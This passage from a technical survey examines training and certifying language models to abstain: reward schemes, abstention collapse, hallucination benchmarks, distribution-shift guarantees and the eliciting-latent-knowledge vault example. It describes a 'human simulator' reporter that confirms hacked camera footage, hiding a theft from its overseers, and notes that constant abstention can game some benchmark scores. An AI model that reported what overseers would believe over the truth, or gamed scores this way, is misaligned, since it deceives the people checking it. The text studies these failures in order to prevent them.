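from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. The scoring thus reproduces Chow's rule, with 1 − t as the cost of an abstention. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9. A model that is 95 per cent sure expects 0.5 points from answering, and one that is 80 per cent sure expects to lose 1 point. For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

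Under this scoring, a model that always abstains gets 0. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, found that all but three of the models it tried were more likely to answer its difficult questions incorrectly than correctly. Even with a penalty of only 1 for a wrong answer, all but those three would have scored higher by always abstaining.

If the threshold is in the question, one model can in principle perform best at every threshold by abstaining whenever its confidence is too low. The leading models of 2025 did not do this. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 of them questions on mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain. Even when the penalty was 100, the models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10 per cent of the time. At that penalty,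 a model that gets 90 per cent of answers right and 10 per cent wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough for models whose training rewarded guessing.

### Fine-tuning on missed questions

A direct remedy is to find the questions a model gets wrong, replace their answers with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the result. The best-known version, R-Tuning, dates from 2024. Wei and colleagues implemented it by having the model answer each training question 256 times and changing the label only if every answer was wrong. This is a lenient test of knowledge, because a model that guesses right on a question 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one right answer in 256. Fine-tuning would therefore usually still teach the model to answer that question.

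On CRAG, R-Tuning reduced Llama's wrong answers from 43.5 to 33.1 per cent with almost no loss of right answers. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same fine-tuning raised abstentions from 0.7 to 91.3 per cent and cut right answers from 83.0 to 2.4 per cent. The model had learned to say "I don't know" far more than to identify the questions it could not answer.

*KARL* (2026) reports a similar failure. Gao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. Its share of right answers fell from 81.7 to 10.3 per cent.

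Even on NaturalQuestions, the abstentions were poorly targeted. The R-Tuning model answered 43.2 per cent of the questions, with a selective risk of 42.6 per cent. The same base model, trained with right-or-wrong rewards, answered every question and was wrong on 43.7 per cent. Compared with that model, R-Tuning gave up more than half of the answers and lowered the error rate among the answers given by about one percentage point.

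### Three-valued rewards

Reinforcement learning scores each of the model's own responses, so a developer can reward abstentions differently from errors. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training with these rewards more than halved Llama's wrong answers on CRAG and increased its right ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the model abstained on 84.5 per cent and answered the rest wrongly. Its performance in mathematics did not decline, with 84.6 per cent right on GSM8K.

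Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. Moving from the lower reward to the higher raised abstentions from 15.4 to 33.7 per cent and cut wrong answers from 26.9 to 15.8 per cent. They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness" score, but that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximise. An owner who weighs errors differently could reasonably prefer another reward.

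Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty instead, a method they call reinforced hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. With no penalty, it answered 11.4 per cent of the test problems wrongly. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25 per cent, with 87.6 per cent still answered correctly. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75 per cent, but the model abstained on 34.4 per cent. Each setting required a separate model. They also tried to train one model to suit every threshold, by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

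Whether these models abstain also depends on chance, because a language model samples its words. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a question whenever the model abstained, up to 64 attempts. Right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent and abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent, but wrong or malformed answers rose from 3 to 7 per cent. Retrying does recover coverage, as they present it, but an operator who repeats the question until the model answers is no longer using the reporter that the tester certified.

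KARL changes the reward according to what the model seems to know. If at least one of a group of attempts at a question is right, both wrong answers and abstentions receive −1. If none is right, abstaining receives +1. On NaturalQuestions, this gave more right answers than TruthRL's fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. The rule can treat a question as known even when the model usually gets it wrong. A model that is right one time in five has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, in which case training penalises it for abstaining.

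In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and tested them on only about 100 questions.

| Method | Model and test | Right / abstained / wrong before (%) | Right / abstained / wrong after (%) |
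|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 48.8 / 7.7 / 43.5 | 48.4 / 18.5 / 33.1 |
| TruthRL, Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 48.8 / 7.7 / 43.5 | 56.6 / 24.0 / 19.4 |
| R-Tuning, Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 |
| TruthRL's reward, Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 |
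| KARL, Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
| TruthRL's reward, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |
| Penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 88.6 / about 0 / 11.4 (trained without a penalty) | 62.9 / 34.4 / 2.8 |
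| Abstention reward of 0.3, Jha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 65.4 / 7.3 / 27.3 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |
| Abstention reward of 0.3, Jha and colleagues | Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | 44.8 / 6.6 / 48.6 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

The best method depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For Llama on NaturalQuestions, KARL scores higher than TruthRL's reward if the penalty is below 1.5 points, and lower if it is above. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 9, both would do worse than a model that never answers, since about a quarter of the answers they give are wrong. The developers did not train them for a 90 per cent threshold, so an owner who needs one cannot rely on these settings to meet it.

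### Collapse into constant abstention

The complete collapse in the last row of the table is not an isolated case. Gao and colleagues call it the abstention trap and trace it to GRPO, a common training algorithm that generates a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstaining always scores above the average, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer better. Once every response is an abstention, all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. In their runs with a batch size of 64, TruthRL's reward led to 100 per cent abstention. KARL avoids this by first training on half of the data with right-or-wrong rewards.

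Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that the collapse can also stop a model from answering questions it would get right. In their analysis, this can happen when a model that answered every training question would lose points on average and the questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers. Training on the many questions where answering loses points then lowers the answer rate on all the others.

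Developers usually add a term to the training objective that holds the model close to its original behaviour, and they might expect it to prevent this. Let v be the model's internal score for answering and v₀ its original value, so that the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Let s be the expected score from answering, and β the strength of the restraining term. For one question, training pushes v by an amount proportional to

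σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [s − β · (v − v₀)].

The first two factors multiply both the reward and the restraint. When the probability of answering is one half, their product is 0.25. When it is 0.002 per cent, the product is 0.00002, so both forces are about 12,500 times weaker for the same value in the brackets. The model can then keep abstaining on almost every question for a very long time. Its average reward has by then risen from a negative number towards zero, so a developer who watches only the average reward sees steady improvement.

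Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering collapsed from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues built the training mix to meet the conditions for collapse, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary training.

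Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition well. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering every question gives a higher average reward than abstaining only when the model's accuracy is above (1 + r)/2. Without an option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8 per cent of the medical questions correctly and Qwen 67.5 per cent.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy at which answering everything breaks even | Granite's abstentions | Qwen's abstentions |
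|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jump as soon as the break-even accuracy exceeds Granite's own accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy stays above break-even throughout. With a sample of 100 questions, the sampling error can easily be ten points, but not seventy. A developer can compare a model's accuracy with the break-even accuracy before training starts. With a penalty of 9, the model would need to answer 90 per cent of the training questions correctly, which rules out most sets of difficult questions. A model that falls short can still recover during training. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, a penalty of 10 drove abstentions on easy puzzles up to 97 per cent before they fell back to 10 per cent. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

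GRPO can also change the effective penalty without anyone noticing, because it usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, a penalty of 9 gives an average of −1.125, a standard deviation of 2.98, and an adjusted reward of −2.65 for the wrong answer. A penalty of 1 gives the same adjusted reward. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, as if the penalty were 1, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90 per cent.

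The opposite failure occurs when a model almost never abstains before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues' Granite model answered "I don't know" to only 0.03 per cent of MATH problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model did not abstain at all. When the model was first fine-tuned on data with a random 30 per cent of the answers replaced by "I don't know", abstentions rose to 39 per cent, but right answers fell from 46 to 35 per cent.

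Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies a threshold to c only when the model goes into use. The weight α has to be greater than 1, or the model can gain by making its answers worse. With α = 0, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and says so expects 0.79 points, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt expects 1.39 points and the deliberate error still gets 1.

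In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised coverage from 47 to about 80 per cent and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear probe, so they did not test whether the model could state it in words. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, whenever errors carried a penalty, reinforced hesitation scored higher on MATH than a model that states its confidence in words. It is not yet clear which approach gives better answers. But for a reporter that needs a certificate, a confidence score has a practical advantage, because the tester can choose a threshold after training, whereas a model that simply outputs "I don't know" has only one threshold.

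### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, false premises, missing details or outdated information. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics and science, where such training concentrates. Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict this, since reasoning training usually rewards right answers but not admitting doubt.

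Newer models vary much more. Artificial Analysis tests them with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

In October 2026, the firm's post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported this rate as 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are for maximum reasoning effort. Earlier models often had much higher rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

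The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it differs from selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answered. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 59 wrong and abstains on 41. Its hallucination rate is 59 per cent, but 6 per cent of its answers are wrong. A second model gets 100 right, gets 36 wrong and abstains on 864. Its hallucination rate is 4 per cent, but 26 per cent of its answers are wrong.

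A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0 per cent. In June 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The firm's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent and the hallucination rate a separate weight of 5 per cent, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that always abstained would therefore earn full marks on the hallucination component.

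The net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is harder to exploit because constant abstention scores 0. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and Opus about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. Their selective risks are about 7 and 21 per cent. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the 6-point gap in net score would be much wider, and Carbon would still beat constant abstention but Opus would not.

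TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, has the same difficulty. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, and its graders count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that refused every question would get a perfect truthfulness score, so the benchmark also scores whether each answer is informative. A developer has to read the two scores together, as with selective risk and coverage.

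### What an answer key can teach

All of these rewards depend on reference answers. In TruthRL and KARL, another language model checks whether a response matches the reference answer. Wei and colleagues repeated their CRAG evaluation with three different judges, and the trained model's share of wrong answers stayed between 18 and 20 per cent, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a fault in one judge. But all three judges used the same reference answers, so their agreement is not evidence that those answers are right.

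The methods train a model to agree with the answer key and to abstain when it expects to disagree. For trivia and mathematics, where the keys are mostly right, this is close to training truthfulness. In the vault, a hacked camera can make the key wrong. Suppose the key has "yes" for whether the diamond is there, but the predictor's internal state implies that it is gone. With a penalty of 9, a reporter that answers "no" loses 9 points, one that abstains gets 0, and one that answers "yes" gains 1. A heavier penalty lowers the score for the true answer and leaves the score for the false one unchanged.

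A confidence score has the same weakness, because a human simulator trained with Che and colleagues' reward would report high confidence on the hacked footage. The model receives no reward on questions without an answer key, so its behaviour on them depends on how it generalises from questions that have one.

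## Abstaining on cases unlike the training data

A certificate based on held-out cases applies to new questions only if both come from the same distribution. Suppose the vault's reporter relies on a scale under the diamond, which reads 10 grams when the diamond is there and 0 when it is gone. The reporter converts a reading of w grams into a probability that the diamond is there with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(5 − w)). This gives 99.3 per cent for a reading of 10 and 0.7 per cent for a reading of 0, so the reporter is 99.3 per cent confident either way. With a threshold of 99 per cent, it answers 3,000 calibration questions without an error and is certified for an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

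The search then starts proposing plans in which a thief swaps the diamond for a 500-gram stone. The reporter answers "yes" with almost 100 per cent confidence, because the formula measures only how far the reading is from the 5-gram boundary. If 1 plan in 20 involves such a swap, 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, which is 50 times the certified limit. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent makes this worse, because the reporter then abstains on every ordinary plan and answers only when a stone is on the scale.

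*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that, for a fixed threshold, a shift in the questions can raise the number of wrong answers per question asked by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. Here the distance is 5 percentage points, and the error rate rises by the full 5. If the old and new questions do not overlap at all, the distance is 1 and the limit rules nothing out.

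### Errors on new cases and abstentions on familiar ones

In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove a guarantee that makes no assumption about how the questions change. Training cases come from a distribution P and new cases from any distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled cases from Q, and tries to keep two rates low:

- the error rate on new cases, which is the probability that a question from Q gets a wrong answer;
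- the abstention rate on familiar cases, which is the probability that the reporter abstains on a question from P.

The questions may change, but the true rule may not. It must belong to the hypothesis class and be right on both distributions.

The unlabelled cases are essential because, without them, an adversary who finds one input that the reporter gets wrong can keep repeating it. Suppose the diamond is there exactly when the reading lies in some unknown interval, and every training case is a NO. As with Kivinen's rectangles, a learner that must never err can then never answer NO to a new reading. But a learner given a batch of 10,000 new readings can count how many fall in each gap between training readings. It abstains in any gap that holds more than ten and answers NO everywhere else. The true interval contains no training reading, so it lies within a single gap, and the learner makes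 at most ten errors.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled cases.
2. Among all rules that fit every label, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs, leaving out those already set aside for abstention.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the remaining questions.

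The true rule fits every label, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, step 2 would find the true rule, or another that disagrees with h even more, and the algorithm would continue. All the rules Rejectron compares agree on the training cases, so it never abstains on them and therefore rarely abstains on other cases from P. The consistent selective strategy (CSS) abstains wherever rules in the version space disagree, whereas Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few new inputs, which allows some errors but increases coverage.

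With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on familiar cases is at most ε* and the error rate on new cases is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the class. For intervals, d = 2. A million labelled and a million unlabelled readings then limit abstention to 1.5 per cent and errors to 3.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For linear rules on a predictor's 4,096 internal values, limits of 1 and 2 per cent would take about 7.7 billion cases of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates must be at least of the order of √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. In ordinary learning, twice as much is roughly enough.

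A developer can also trade a lower error rate for a higher abstention rate, or the reverse. In a version for a single batch, the adversary sees the training data and the trained classifier, then can replace any number of the new inputs. With a million interval readings, Rejectron can limit errors to 0.1 per cent of the batch and abstentions on unreplaced inputs to at most 8.4 per cent of the batch.

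These guarantees weaken quickly if no rule is perfect. If the best rule may be wrong on 1 case in 1,000, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on new cases and its abstention rate on familiar ones both stay below about 1.1 per cent. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the best rule's error is λ and the learner may abstain on a share η of familiar cases, the learner cannot guarantee an error rate on new cases below the order of λ/η. If λ is 0.1 per cent and η is 1 per cent, λ/η is 10 per cent. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an algorithm that comes close to this limit, apart from a term for its own training error.

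Rejectron is useful for a reporter because it can find an ambiguity without labels for the new cases. The direct translator and the human simulator both fit the easy set. If both are in the class and they disagree on more than a share ε of the new plans, the algorithm must abstain on some of those plans before it stops. If hidden thefts make up less than ε of the plans, it may answer wrongly on every theft.

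Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then added either capitals or thousands of near-copies of images that a classifier had got wrong. A second model learned to tell training images from new ones, and the system abstained on images that looked new. At a suitable threshold, both rates were low in both tests. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain from training data alone, had an error rate of 0.8 per cent in the test with capitals and 76.8 per cent in the test with near-copies. Half the images in the second test were ordinary letters, so an error rate that high probably describes the near-copies alone.

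### Silence on everything new

The guarantee limits abstentions only on familiar cases. Suppose P consists of plans that use one actuator and Q of plans that use many. A reporter that answers correctly on every one-actuator plan and abstains on all others has an abstention rate of zero on P and an error rate of zero on Q. It meets the guarantee but does not help with any plan that the owner cannot already judge.

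Goldwasser and colleagues chose this measure deliberately. If the new cases resemble nothing in the training data, abstaining on all of them may be the right response, so no method can promise an absolute limit on abstention there. They prove a relative one:

abstention on Q ≤ abstention on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

This limit is useful for small shifts but gives no guarantee when P and Q do not overlap. A second limit applies to kinds of question that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P. Abstentions on those kinds make up a share of all questions from Q that is at most Λ times the abstention rate on P. For example, if the reporter abstains on 1 per cent of familiar plans, abstentions on kinds of plan that have become at most 20 times as common make up at most 20 per cent of the new questions.

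Like the marginal rate in conformal abstention, the error rate counts wrong answers per question asked, so when coverage is low, it can be low even if selective risk is high.

### Unusual inputs in a stream

An owner who needs each answer at once cannot wait for a batch of new plans. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study questions that arrive one at a time. In each round, the question either comes from a fixed distribution or is chosen and injected by an adversary. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label, which is correct even for injected questions, but it never learns which questions were injected. Its score is the number of wrong answers on all questions plus the number of abstentions on questions from the fixed distribution, so abstaining on an injected question adds nothing to the score.

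In KWIK learning, an adversary can force endless abstentions on thresholds, but thresholds become learnable again if abstaining on readings the adversary injects carries no penalty. Suppose the learner knows how often ordinary readings fall in each range. A new reading inside the gap where the threshold might lie splits the gap in two, and the learner gives the answer that would place the threshold in the part with more ordinary readings. If that answer is wrong, the threshold is in the other part, which holds at most half of the gap's ordinary readings. After 20 mistakes, fewer than one ordinary reading in a million falls in the gap, and the learner abstains there from then on. Over a million questions, it makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one ordinary question on average, however many readings the adversary injects.

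For any class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues' learner has a total error of the order of d² · log T over T questions, provided it knows the ordinary distribution. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of mistakes to at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3),

with an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary questions. For intervals and a million questions, this allows 96 mistakes.

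Learners that don't know the distribution do much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, found a class with d = 1 on which every such learner has a total error of at least the order of √T, or about 1,000 in a million questions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, if the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then determined the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for such an adversary. For some classes, a learner that makes on the order of T^a mistakes must abstain on at least the order of d · T^(1 − a) ordinary questions, and their algorithm achieves this trade-off for every class. With d = 1 and a million questions, a learner that makes 100 mistakes would abstain about 10,000 times,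 ignoring constants.

The vault's search reacts to the reporter, so it is closer to an adaptive adversary. Against such an adversary, Blanchard and colleagues' bound on abstentions over T questions, for linear rules with p features, gains a factor of order p⁵ · (log T)⁵. With ten features and a million questions, this factor is about 5 × 10¹⁰, far more than the number of questions.

Heinzler's 2025 thesis corrects some of the proofs by Goel and colleagues and extends the model to noisy labels. The adversary still chooses only the questions, but random noise may now flip any label. The main difficulty is deciding when the learner has enough evidence to update. Heinzler proves guarantees on mistakes and abstentions for a learner that abstains when plausible thresholds disagree. These guarantees cover only thresholds, so the problem remains open for richer classes.

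### When one error cannot be undone

A limit on the number of mistakes is useful when each mistake does little harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take, where a wrong guess wastes a little computation. In the vault, we may lose the diamond the first time the reporter answers "yes" falsely.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Most online learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works, which is acceptable only if catastrophes are impossible. The paper lets the agent ask a mentor for help. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over the whole run. This standard is severe because small risks add up over time.

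The paper assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Even with this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking the mentor about a fixed share of questions or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an online learner could learn the mentor's rule in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, then there is an algorithm that avoids this tradeoff. Both the share of questions it passes to the mentor and its added risk compared with the mentor approach zero as the run gets longer.

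*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent keeps a set of plausible world models and either follows the policy with the best worst case across those models or defers to a mentor. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very likely never cause an unprecedented event. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results use the mentor as the standard, so they offer no protection if the mentor believes the hacked footage.

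A learner that sees the correct label only when it abstains can't check the answers it gives. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting. Its algorithm keeps the rules that no label has contradicted. When these rules disagree, it abstains with a small probability p and otherwise gives one of their answers. The random abstentions expose a bad rule after about 1/p mistakes, so a smaller p means more mistakes. Over T questions, the learner can keep its mistakes on the order of T^μ if it accepts about T^(1 − μ) more abstentions than the best error-free rule in its class. That rule may abstain often, and if the only error-free rule always abstains, a learner that always abstains matches it exactly.

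### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset for a 10 per cent error target, then used them on another. The models broke the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Without abstention, they were wrong on 40 to 84 per cent of the new material, which makes the target very demanding. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target is α, even a perfect confidence score requires it to abstain on at least

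(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For a 10 per cent target, this is 33 per cent when μ is 40 per cent and 82 per cent when μ is 84 per cent.

Adjusting the threshold after each observed error did not help, and the method again missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that also saw the right answers to questions the model abstained on missed the target in none of them, because it released answers only when it could certify them. Kotte proves that this extra feedback is necessary. If a method ever answers, and learns the truth only about the questions it answers, an adversary can make it break its guarantee.

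A threshold set on one dataset can also be too strict for another. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, thresholds set on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, made the Qwen and Gemma models abstain on every question in another, ARC Challenge. Thresholds transferred better in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), where those set on one benchmark of long factual answers, LongFact, kept error rates broadly near their targets on another, FactScore.

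Abstention tends to help less the further the questions are from the training data. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small language models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, answering only the 40 per cent of sentences with the highest confidence cut the error rate from 34.3 to below 2 per cent. On somewhat different text, abstention cut it from 58.8 to between 15 and 25 per cent, but the models answered only a small share of the sentences. On very different text, about 95 per cent of sentences contained an error, and no confidence signal could be used to isolate a usefully large group of correct ones.

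Probes on a model's internal state look promising for reporters on familiar questions, but they are particularly sensitive to distribution shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's output was reliable. They scored each reliability signal by how well it ranked outputs for abstention, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and one of the more robust probes.

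| Signal | Length of output | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on one dataset from a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the middle layer | Short | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the whole output | Short | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe on the middle layer | Long | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the whole output | Long | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The output's probability needs no training, so a change of training data cannot affect it. It was the better signal for short answers under a large shift, but was useless for long ones. Probes trained on each new dataset could still find information about correctness in the internal states, but the way the states related to correctness had changed.

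*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) shows the same pattern for code. Changing the programming language lowered a probe's chance of ranking a correct program above an incorrect one by 9 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder and 17 for gpt-oss, but the drop was less than half a point for the models' own confidence. If a developer picks a probe because it does best on familiar questions, it may therefore be the first signal to fail on new ones.

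### Guaranteeing answers on the new cases

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a certificate that limits selective risk on the new distribution and guarantees that the reporter answers at least a share β of the new questions. If the procedure cannot establish both, it issues no certificate.

The method gives more weight to calibration cases of kinds that have become more common. Suppose complicated plans make up 5 per cent of the calibration set but 50 per cent of the new plans. The reporter answers every question, with error rates of 2 per cent on complicated plans and 0.1 per cent on simple ones. The unweighted error rate is about 0.2 per cent. The method gives each complicated plan a weight of ten, and the weighted estimate is 1.05 per cent, the true rate on the new plans. The coverage floor requires only unlabelled new questions.

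This works only if no kind of question has become more than a fixed number of times as common as it was in calibration, which rules out kinds that never occurred there. Liu and colleagues prove that if the weights are unknown and could be anything within that limit, no amount of data is always enough. Their practical version assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of kinds listed in advance. In a simulated test of 1,024 settings, it issued certificates in 8, compared with 583 when it was given the true weights. None of these certificates was wrong. When the questions changed from Wikipedia articles to news stories, the procedure issued no certificate.

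Of these results, only the certificate from Liu and colleagues sets a chosen minimum for coverage on the new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues limit abstention on new cases only to the extent that those cases overlap with the old ones, and Goel and colleagues let the learner abstain on every injected question. The mentor results limit requests for help over the whole stream, but the learner could still send every plan of a rare new kind to the mentor. If a form of tampering has no counterpart in the calibration data, the owner can count how many questions about it the reporter answers, but none of these methods guarantees that the reporter will answer any of them correctly.

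## Questions whose answers nobody can check

Training labels, KWIK teachers and calibration sets all depend on someone who knows the right answers. Christiano and colleagues proposed reporters for questions whose right answers nobody knows, such as whether the diamond survives a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. On those questions, a reporter covered by the earlier guarantees either gives no answers or relies on an assumption that nobody can test.

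### Where the two reporters agree

Suppose the hypothesis class contains only the direct translator and the human simulator. Both fit every label in the easy set, so both stay in the version space, and a rule such as the consistent selective strategy answers only when they agree. The table shows four cases, assuming the predictor forecasts each one correctly. Its entries are inferred from the definitions of the two reporters, not taken from an experiment.

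| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | I don't know |
| The diamond stays, but a fault makes the camera show an old picture | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | I don't know |

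The agreement rule abstains on every theft that would fool a person, because the two reporters disagree about each one. It can still filter plans well. Suppose the predicted footage shows the diamond for 1,000 plans, and 50 of these hide a theft. The human simulator approves all 1,000, including the 50 thefts. The agreement rule approves only the 950 safe plans, so an operator who runs only approved plans never loses the diamond.

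If the class contained only these two rules, the owner could work out what an abstention means. When the footage shows the diamond, the human simulator answers "yes", so an abstention means that the direct translator answered "no". But a real class contains many other rules that fit the easy set. If the easy set contains only plans with at most 20 commands, one such rule gives the direct translator's answer for those plans and the opposite answer for longer ones. The agreement rule then abstains on every longer plan, safe or not, so its abstentions give the owner no information about theft.

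### When every candidate is wrong

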